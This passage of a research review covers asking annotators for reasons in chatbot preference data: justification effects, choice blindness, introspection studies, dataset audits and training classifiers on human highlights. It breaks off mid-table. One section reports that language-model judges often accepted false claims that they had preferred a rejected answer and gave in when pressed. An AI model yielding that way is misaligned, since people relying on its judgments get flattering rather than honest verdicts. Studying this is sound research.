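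### Choosing what one can defend

People may also change a choice because another option would be easier to justify. *Reason-Based Choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes students who considered buying a cheap vacation after a difficult exam. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed, but only about a third would buy it before they knew the result. Passing is a reason to celebrate and failing is a reason to recover, but a student still waiting for the result has no definite reason to go.

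In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The inferior option gives people a reason to pick the better one, which clearly beats it. Simonson found that the effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. An annotator who has to defend a ranking of three chatbot answers could be affected in the same way.

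Accountability distorts judgment only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on people who expect to explain themselves. They found that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn about the requirement before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who already know the audience's views can conform to them. Annotation instructions that describe the qualities the developer hopes to see would encourage such conformity.

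Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Böhm and Pfister in which people chose among eight prizes. People who chose in private through a mail lottery relied more on their feelings about the prizes, while those who chose in public on a television show relied more on how useful the prizes were.

### What required reasons do to labels

Asking for reasons clearly helps in some annotation tasks. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid online workers to judge on a four-point scale whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support each judgment. Labels from this version agreed better with those of trained judges. The researchers ignored the copied sentences in this analysis, so the improvement came from the request alone.

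The researchers suggest that asking for a supporting excerpt made workers more careful and discouraged cheating. A worker can click a random answer immediately, but finding a plausible excerpt to support it takes about as much work as doing the task properly. In another version, a second worker used the excerpt to check or correct the first worker's judgment. This improved the labels further with the same number of workers and the same total cost.

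The extra time was small for people who knew the task. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) expanded the analysis of the same experiment, which collected over 10,000 judgments. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds when they copied an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. The workers who kept going may have been the ones who found the task easy, so the comparison could understate the extra time others needed. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators slowed down far more, but they had to mark several passages in each movie review instead of copying one excerpt.

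*ER-Test* (2022) found that asking annotators for reasons did not improve their agreement. Agreement was 0.74 among annotators who gave only labels and 0.70 among those who also marked their reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers paid 25 cents per item for labels alone and 35 cents for labels with explanations, based on rough estimates of how long each would take. They also removed workers who submitted low-effort answers. If requiring reasons helps mainly by discouraging careless work, removing these workers would have left little room for improvement.

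Written explanations might help for similar reasons, but the evidence is weaker. For *e-ViL* (2021), workers labeled how a sentence related to an image, highlighted the words that led to their decision, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The researchers conjectured that having to justify a label in writing probably made it more accurate.

These tasks have reference answers, or at least answers that careful people should mostly agree on, but preferences usually don't. If asking for reasons makes annotators agree more about which chatbot answer is better, we can't tell from the agreement alone whether they are reading more carefully or all relying on the same easily named feature.

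Asking people to draw on their own experience can even make them disagree more. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators prompted to recall personal experience based their judgments on their own position more often, but they were no more tentative. Of their written reasons, 70.8 percent committed to a single interpretation, compared with 64.2 percent in the control group. They disagreed more because they reached confident conclusions from different positions.

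Developers could save annotators some writing by suggesting reasons to choose from, but the suggestions are another source of influence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a language model's reasons for or against an answer changed how plausible people thought the answer was. An annotator who selects a suggested reason may be adopting the model's preference.

### Ordinary instability

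Annotators also change their verdicts when nobody asks for reasons, so developers need to know how much change to expect without such a request. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings in two existing datasets. In one, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

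These inconsistencies affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographics, ideology or the other traits they tested, so screening people in advance would be difficult.

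The 18.6 percent figure is an imperfect baseline because it measures what happens when some annotators leave the sample, and removing people at random would also reverse some close votes. Still, if a developer asks for reasons and about a fifth of majority verdicts change, the request may not be the cause.

### Which preference to train on

If people give different verdicts with and without reasons, developers have to decide which ones to use. One argument for using verdicts given with reasons is that asking for reasons filters out careless answers and reactions that people wouldn't endorse. Wilson and colleagues accept that analyzing reasons can help when the original feeling is harmful, as with racial prejudice. Other people can also examine and challenge a stated reason. For example, an annotator may like the confident tone of a medical answer but reject the advice after having to defend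 it.

On the other hand, most chatbot users won't write down why they like an answer. If developers want to predict whether users will be satisfied, verdicts given without reasons are closer to how people use chatbots. The poster study suggests that preferences formed while analyzing reasons may not last. Training on such preferences could also reward features that are easy for people to name and for a model to exaggerate, such as the number of details.

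If people construct their preferences on the spot, they may have no true preference for developers to recover. Asking for reasons then changes which considerations seem relevant, and developers have to decide which conditions produce the judgment they want. For factual accuracy and harm, the evidence from labeling tasks favors requiring reasons in advance, because careful checking matters more than a first impression. For humor, tone and visual style, collecting the verdict first seems safer. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, since the main experiments involved jams, posters and web pages instead of chatbot answers.

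### Measuring the shift

Developers can measure the effect on their own task before collecting a full dataset. Suppose they have 400 pairs of chatbot answers and 400 annotators. They randomly divide the annotators into four groups of 100 and give each annotator 20 pairs, so each pair gets five verdicts from each group.

| Group | Instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Choose the better answer | Baseline |
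| B | Same as A | Shows how often two groups differ by chance |
| C | Choose, then explain, one pair at a time | Shows whether earlier explanations affect later choices |
| D | Write reasons for and against both answers, then choose | Shows the effect of thinking about reasons first |

The developers then find each group's majority verdict on each pair. Suppose that without reasons, 75 percent of people would prefer the same answer in every pair. Groups A and B would have different majorities for about 19 percent of pairs by chance, because each majority depends on only five people. If writing reasons first lowers the 75 percent figure to 65 percent, groups A and D would differ on about 29 percent. The request would account for the extra 10 percentage points, or about 40 of the 400 pairs. To check whether a gap this large could arise by chance, the developers can repeatedly shuffle the annotators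 among the groups and recalculate the gap.

They should also check which features gain or lose influence on annotators' choices. For example, annotators might choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time in group A and 67 percent in group D. If individual annotators' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7-point increase runs from about 3 to 11 points. The calculation should use one rate per annotator, because treating all 2,000 verdicts in a group as independent would make the interval too narrow.

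Three weeks later, the developers can ask groups A and D to judge the same pairs again, with neither group giving reasons. If group A repeats 80 percent of its choices and group D only 70 percent, some of the preferences that group D formed while writing reasons did not last.

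## Checking whether the stated reason drove the judgment

Comparing groups of annotators can show whether asking for reasons changes their choices, but not whether those reasons drove the choices. An annotator could choose the same answer with or without the request and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how often people give such reasons.

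### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against self-reports. In one study, 52 passersby compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

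Nisbett and Wilson's argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. People often misreport what influenced their judgments.
2. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation make the same mistakes.
3. People therefore probably explain themselves as an outsider would, by thinking of something that would plausibly cause such a judgment.
4. Even an accurate explanation therefore doesn't show that people can observe the causes of their judgments, because the plausible cause may just happen to be the real one.

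They found that people overlooked real influences, as with the stockings, and also reported influences that had no effect. In one study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hallway. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55 percent of the students said it had lowered at least one.

The main evidence for the second premise is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counselor, then rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each one changed the ratings. Participants estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed how much each detail would influence their own ratings.

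| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders' guesses about it were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

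These correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they don't show how well any one person understood their own judgment. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the features. Similarly, an annotator who is asked to rate features separately and likes a chatbot answer overall could rate its clarity and accuracy too highly, then sincerely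 give those ratings as the reason for liking it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking study, the researchers had to infer the real cause of the choice. A later method avoids this by asking people to explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, a card with the other face was hidden behind the visible one (described in the researchers' *Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). The experimenter used it to hand people the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

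According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The British Psychological Society's Research Digest reports that these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Interviews afterward suggested that people hadn't simply been afraid to mention the swaps.

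Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Confabulation means inventing an explanation without realizing it. If someone says they chose a woman for her earrings, but only the rejected woman wore earrings, the earrings can't have caused the choice. The result is less clear when the reason is something the two faces share, such as a nice smile.

People are somewhat better at noticing swaps when they care about the subject. Wu reports that when experimenters reversed people's answers to a survey of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and half of the changes, but some then defended the reversed positions. This fits Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgment, in which people judge by quick, automatic reactions and use conscious reasoning mainly to justify the result. But reasoning can sometimes affect the judgment itself. In experiments by Ng and colleagues,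 people who thought about reasons beforehand gave different moral judgments.

### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu also tried the method on chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and explained 10 of their choices. In four of those 10 cases, the page asking for the explanation showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice. The workers did not detect 91 percent of these 200 swaps.

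One participant compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and repeated its error as the reason.

Such clear confabulation was less common than the 91 percent figure suggests. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

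| Explanation | Share of the 200 trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the answer the person really chose | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer included |
| Describes the swapped answer | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped answer included |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

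In 111 undetected swaps, the explanation clearly described one answer, and 62 percent of these explanations described the answer the person had really chosen. These people still remembered something about the answer they liked. Some may even have noticed the swap and said nothing, since Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation explicitly mentioned it.

The design also made swaps hard to notice. Participants saw only one answer while they wrote, with no label such as A or B, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Many professional annotation tools keep both answers on screen, which would probably make swaps much easier to catch. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time, so many of the pairs may also have been close to a tie.

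The experiment shows that some people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make. The explanations for undetected swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write, so developers couldn't use length or writing time to filter them out. But the experiment doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, because someone who makes up a reason for a swapped answer may still have known why they preferred the one they chose.

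### AI judges and reversed labels

Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't remove the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. The models could still read their earlier reasoning, and when Wu removed it, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, in one case from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. When Wu instead told the models to reconsider because the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time. Wu tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current ones may do better.

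Wu also trained reward models on comparisons with some labels randomly reversed. For a small model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed. For a larger model, it halved at about 33 percent. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed at first, falling 0.9 percentage points in the small model with 10 percent of labels reversed.

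The Bradley–Terry model explains part of this. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 points higher than another, so that people choose it 82 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the labels are reversed, it wins only 69 percent of the recorded comparisons, and the model fits a score gap of 0.8. The gap has nearly halved, but the better answer still scores higher. Reversed labels did make the reward models worse at picking the best of up to 64 answers.

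However, the experiment with people gives no estimate of how many labels choice blindness would reverse. Wu's participants chose before the swap, so their recorded verdicts were still correct and only their reasons were unreliable. A developer who trained on those reasons could reward a feature of the rejected answer.

### People who knew their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report recent evidence on the other side in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, from five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterward, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

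The researchers estimated how much each attribute had really mattered by fitting a model to each person's choices. In the standard version, the value of option $h$ is

$$V(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\,x_j(h),$$

where $x_j(h)$ is how well the option does on attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 1.0. Someone with weights of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen values A at about 0.72 and B at 0.50. With the weights reversed, A is worth 0.33 and B 0.83. One choice reveals little about the weights, but 100 choices with different combinations of attributes can pin them down fairly well.

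Many people don't weigh everything up like this, so Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler rules, such as deciding by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute considered. The standard version was the best fit for only 40 percent of people. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, which may have made people seem to know less about their choices than they did.

The average correlation between people's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

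The other two studies tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim about outsiders. Each outsider saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for estimating that person's weights accurately. For homes, the outsiders' correlations averaged 0.17 lower than those of the people who had made the choices, and for movies they averaged 0.25 lower. People therefore knew something about their choices that an outsider couldn't work out by watching. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, but they acknowledge that it could also have come from memories of past choices or from people's beliefs about what they are like.

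People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified their whole method of choosing, compared with about 17 percent by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it. Developers therefore can't rely on a personality test to find annotators who know their own reasons.

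Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, found a weaker correlation of about 0.54 when 239 people chose among houses with six attributes. They measured it across people for each attribute, so it isn't directly comparable with Morris and colleagues' figures. They also had each person make a new set of choices a day or two later. Weights fitted to one set predicted about 83 percent of the choices in the other, and the weights people reported did almost as well, at about 81 percent. Guessing would get 33 percent.

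### Whether position was the wrong question

Some critics argue that the people in the stocking study gave true reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that shoppers usually look at items from left to right and compare each one with the one before. If they prefer the new item whenever it seems at least as good, and all the items are identical, they will end up with the last one, on the far right. Their choice still depends on quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which they look. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing four apartments and renting the last one, seen on a Thursday. It would be odd to conclude that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

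To show that people were unaware of the real cause, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask them whether they had compared the stockings one after another. More generally, Newell and Shanks say that a fair test of awareness should ask about the immediate cause of a decision, as soon as possible afterward, with the same information available. They also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than outsiders did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that skeptics ask people about the causes of a decision process, when introspection could reveal only the process itself.

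The dispute is unresolved. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

An annotator's honest reason isn't enough to rule out bias in training data. If annotators compare answers in order and tend to favor the last one, "it was better quality" may be a true account of how they decided. But a reward model trained on their choices would still learn from the arbitrary order of the answers, so developers need to know about the effect of position even if annotators couldn't be expected to report it.

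### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes in a table, had people use them 100 times, and then asked about the same list. Wu's participants had to notice what distinguished two unfamiliar texts, remember it, and put it into words. An annotator who has just read two long chatbot answers is more like Wu's participants, unless the developers provide a list of features.

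The studies also covered different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues measured people's knowledge of attributes they were supposed to consider, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would find implausible. Someone could accurately report that a home's size matters more to them than its kitchen and still tend, without noticing, to choose the home on the right. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible and have few plausible alternatives. Morris and colleagues' results fit that prediction but contradict the claim that outsiders do just as well.

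Another difference is that a weight summarizes many choices, while a written reason usually explains just one. People may know that they generally prefer detailed answers but wrongly give detail as the reason for a choice they based on tone.

Developers can therefore trust annotators' reports of their general priorities among listed features more than their free-text reasons for individual choices. Keeping both answers visible and asking soon after each choice should help annotators remember their reasons, although explaining one choice may then influence the next. Neither precaution would reveal an influence that annotators don't suspect, such as an answer's position.

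### Finding what the choices depend on

To check written reasons, developers first need an independent estimate of what the choices depend on. They can get one by looking for features in the data, since chatbot answers don't come with a table of nine attributes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven preference datasets in three steps.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features, in this case about four out of 32.

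Next, a language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature was especially strong. A second model used the description to judge 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these judgments matched its values.

Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices, while controlling for length:

$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

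where $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means that people tend to choose answers with more of the feature.

Together, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model did. Some results were hard to anticipate. On LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, emphasizing sustainability lowered that chance by 34 points.

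The sustainability result shows why developers shouldn't treat such a feature as a reason. About three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left, so they were unlikely to be hostile to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance, and their written reasons could have made that clear.

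Part of Community Alignment includes such reasons, and Movva and colleagues used them to check their features. A language model compared each of 5,000 explanations with the four or so features that distinguished the two answers. It found a match for 60.4 percent of explanations, compared with 33.3 percent for features that did not distinguish the answers. This suggests that annotators often mention real differences between the answers, but it doesn't show that those differences drove their choices, since someone inventing a reason would also look for a real difference.

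### Auditing a dataset

An audit can combine these methods. It needs a dataset in which each annotator has explained many choices. It should end with an experiment, because features that tend to occur together are hard to separate using existing choices alone.

The developers start with a list of features that includes the ones discovered automatically, the ones annotators mention, and ones they seldom mention, such as length. They then fit a model to all the features at once:

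$$P(\text{first answer chosen})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_k+\sum_j \beta_{jk}\,d_j\Big).$$

Here $d_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first answer has than the second, $\beta_{jk}$ is the weight annotator $k$ gives that feature, and $\alpha_k$ is the annotator's tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. This tendency is measurable only if the answers appear in random order.

Each annotator needs separate weights because a reason can be true for one person but not for most others. In Community Alignment, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs. When an annotator has made few choices, the developers can start from the group's average weights and adjust them to fit that person.

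Next, someone who can't see the verdicts records which features each explanation mentions, and whether the annotator considers them good or bad. The developers turn these records into stated weights. For example, if an annotator praises detail in 40 percent of the pairs where the answers differ in detail, and complains about it in 5 percent, the stated weight could be 0.35. The developers can then use both sets of weights to predict choices they left out when fitting the model.

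These predictions need a baseline, since sensible reasons would predict many choices no matter who wrote them. Nisbett and Wilson recommended comparing people's reports with what they believe about the average person. A simple version for annotators is to predict each person's choices from other people's stated weights. Suppose this predicts 64 percent of choices correctly, compared with 68 percent for the annotator's own stated weights and 72 percent for the fitted weights. The stated weights then contain some information specific to the annotator, but only about half as much as the weights fitted to their choices.

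The last step is to change the features annotators cited and see whether their choices change. Suppose an annotator says they chose an answer because it was "more detailed". The developers remove the extra detail while keeping the tone and accuracy the same, then show the annotator the new pair a few weeks later. They also repeat some pairs unchanged to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

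Even when the stated reason is true, removing the feature it names won't reverse every choice. If the chosen answer leads by 1.5 points and detail accounts for 1 of them, removing the detail lowers its chance of winning from 82 to 62 percent. Choices would then reverse in 38 percent of edited pairs, compared with 18 percent of unchanged ones. With 400 pairs of each kind, spread across many annotators, the 95 percent margin of error for this 20-point difference is about 6 points. The developers should also swap the order of the answers in some pairs, and edit some features that nobody mentioned.

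| How often annotators name the feature | Weight in their choices | Effect of changing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | High | Choices change | The reason is often true |
| Often | High | Little change | The feature occurs together with something else that matters |
| Often | Low | Little change | The reason is easy to give but seldom true |
| Rarely | High | Choices change | Annotators don't notice the influence or don't report it |

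The editing has to be careful, because removing detail also shortens an answer and may make it less convincing. Asking other people to check that only the intended feature changed would catch some of these problems.

An audit can show which kinds of reasons to trust and which annotators tend to give accurate ones, but it can't verify individual reasons. If removing detail raises reversals by 20 points, detail mattered in some of the choices, but that figure doesn't show which ones.

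## Training text classifiers on highlighted passages

Developers can't verify every reason an annotator gives, so a training method has to work even when some reasons are wrong. The first method for highlighted passages, which Zaidan and colleagues tried on movie reviews in 2007, penalizes the classifier for going against a highlight but still allows it to. Highlights clearly improved the simple classifiers of that period. The gains have been less reliable with newer models, except perhaps when a language model uses the highlights to rewrite its own answers.

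### Deleting the evidence

The researchers asked annotators to highlight the words that would most strongly tell someone to see the movie or to avoid it, without going out of their way to mark everything. One of the researchers highlighted 1,800 reviews, marking an average of between eight and nine passages in each. For every highlight, the researchers made a contrast document, a copy of the review without that passage.

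Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM). It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Training looks for small weights that meet two requirements:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) &\ge 1-\xi_i\\
y_i\,(w\cdot x_i-w\cdot v_{ij}) &\ge \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $w$ holds the word weights, $x_i$ lists the words in review $i$, $v_{ij}$ lists those left in its $j$th contrast document, and $y_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The first requirement, which is standard for SVMs, is that each review's score falls on the correct side of zero by a margin. The second is that the original review scores further toward its correct label than the contrast document does, by at least $\mu$. Like a preference comparison, this constrains only the difference between two scores,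 so a positive review's contrast document may still be classified as positive. The $\xi$ terms measure how far the classifier falls short of each requirement, and training penalizes them. Developers can set a lower penalty for highlights than for labels if they trust the highlights less.

Suppose a review reads, "The film opens in Boston. The romance was enchanting," and the annotator highlights "romance was enchanting". A few other positive reviews in the training data also happen to mention Boston. The table compares two possible sets of weights, with $\mu$ set to 0.8.

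| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Boston" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "romance" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "enchanting" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All other words | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the full review | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Score of the contrast document | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Difference (at least 0.8 required) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both sets give the full review the same score, so the label can't decide between them. The highlight favors the second set, because under the first set the score hardly falls when the evidence disappears. In a classifier that adds up word weights, the second requirement simply means that the highlighted words must together be worth at least $\mu$, as long as they don't also appear elsewhere in the review. (The real method also rescales each review to a standard length.)

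With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, removing about a third of the errors. But highlighting took most annotators about twice as long as labeling, so 800 highlighted reviews took roughly as much time as 1,600 labeled ones. Training on 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent for 1,600 reviews with labels alone, a difference of less than two test reviews. The better argument for highlights is that accuracy from labels alone was leveling off, while highlights still improved it.

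The unhighlighted text mattered too. An ordinary SVM did worse when trained on reviews with the highlighted passages removed, and worse still when trained on only those passages.

### Modeling the annotator

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast documents with a model of how annotators choose what to highlight. Apart from terms that keep the weights small, training maximizes

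$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+C\sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i\mid x_i,y_i,\theta).$$

The first sum favors word weights $\theta$ that predict the labels $y_i$. The second favors weights that would explain the highlights $r_i$, given the annotator's habits $\phi$, such as how long the highlights tend to be and whether they end at punctuation. In "romance was enchanting", the annotator probably marked "was" only because it lies between two relevant words. The model can account for this through $\phi$ instead of treating "was" as praise.

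A word's weight affects its chance of being highlighted. In one positive review, "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13, which made its odds of being highlighted about seven times those of a word with no weight. The researchers deliberately kept $\phi$ from recording that annotators often highlight particular words, such as "great", because the model could then have explained the highlights without changing $\theta$, the only part that classifies new reviews.

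They also had to set $C$ between about 1/300 and 1/50, because a hundred reviews contain only 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each of which is inside or outside a highlight. Without this correction, the model predicted highlights better but labels worse.

With 100 training reviews, the newer method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for each of four annotators, compared with 1 to 3 points for the contrast method. The gain was usually smaller when the model used one annotator's habits to interpret another's highlights. With 1,600 reviews, the two methods did not differ significantly. The newer method also has an advantage for images, because the contrast method requires deleting a region and it is unclear what a developer should put in its place.

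### Weighting sentences in a neural network

Word weights can't capture much of a long document's structure. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used a neural network that detects short patterns of words and represents each sentence as a list of numbers. They first trained it on the highlights to estimate whether each sentence was evidence for a positive label, evidence for a negative label, or neutral. They then represented the whole document as a weighted sum of its sentences:

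$$x_{\text{doc}}=\sum_j \max(p_j^{\text{pos}},\,p_j^{\text{neg}})\,x_j.$$

If the network gives the Boston sentence probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, and the romance sentence 0.90 and 0.03, their weights are 0.04 and 0.90. A final stage learns to predict the label from the weighted sum. Nobody has to highlight new documents, because the network estimates the probabilities itself.

Four of the five datasets consisted of medical articles about clinical trials, and the task was to judge whether each trial had avoided a particular source of bias. The articles averaged about 300 sentences, with fewer than one highlighted sentence for every three articles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

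| Task | All sentences count equally | Sentence weights learned from labels | Sentence weights learned from highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to treatments | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Concealment of assignments | 72.9 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Blinding of people measuring outcomes | 63.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| Movie reviews | 87.1 | 86.7 | 90.4 |

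The middle column is the fairest comparison, since that network could also give some sentences more weight than others. Highlights improved on its score by 2 to 6 points. A single label reveals little about which of 300 sentences matters, so highlights are especially informative in documents this long.

### Measuring agreement and faithfulness

By 2019, many models could highlight the evidence for their own predictions, but researchers were testing them on different data with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format and proposed standard measures.

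Some of these measure how well the model's highlights agree with a person's. One divides the number of words that both highlighted by the number that either highlighted, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If the person marks "romance was enchanting" and the model marks "was enchanting", the overlap is 2/3, which counts as a match. If the model marks just "enchanting", the overlap is 1/3, which doesn't.

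Two others measure faithfulness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability the model gives its predicted label after reading the full text, $m(x\setminus r)$ is the probability without the highlighted words, and $m(r)$ is the probability from those words alone. If these are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores. However, deleting words produces broken text unlike anything in training, so the probability may change because of the damage as well as the missing evidence.

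The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by attention, the weights a network uses when it combines information from different words, and by LIME, which tests how predictions change when the input changes. On movie reviews, attention matched people's highlights better (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Training on human highlights often improved agreement with them, but this wasn't strongly related to accuracy.

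*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) helps explain why. It tested a two-part system built on BERT, an early transformer language model. One part selects words, and the other predicts the label from them. Training the first part on human highlights lowered accuracy on two of three datasets. On reading comprehension, accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.0 percent, even though BERT reached 74 percent when it was given only the passages that people had highlighted. That advantage lasted only while at least 60 percent of the highlighted words remained, and the trained system found 53 percent of them. A version that found 78 percent reached 71.2 percent accuracy. The best versions for the other two datasets gained 1.3 and 0.4 points over ordinary BERT. Each was the best of up to 72 versions per dataset, so these results could overstate the benefit.

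Human highlights don't always help a model classify text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that giving a model only the highlighted passages improved its accuracy on full movie reviews, but not on short review excerpts or a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia.

### Added distracting text

A model that predicts only from selected sentences should be able to ignore irrelevant ones. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a misleading sentence to each text without changing the correct answer. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, "Jason Bourne was unmarried" was added to a passage about Lopez.

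The table shows scores before and after the addition for models that select sentences.

| Task | Trained without human highlights | Trained with human highlights |
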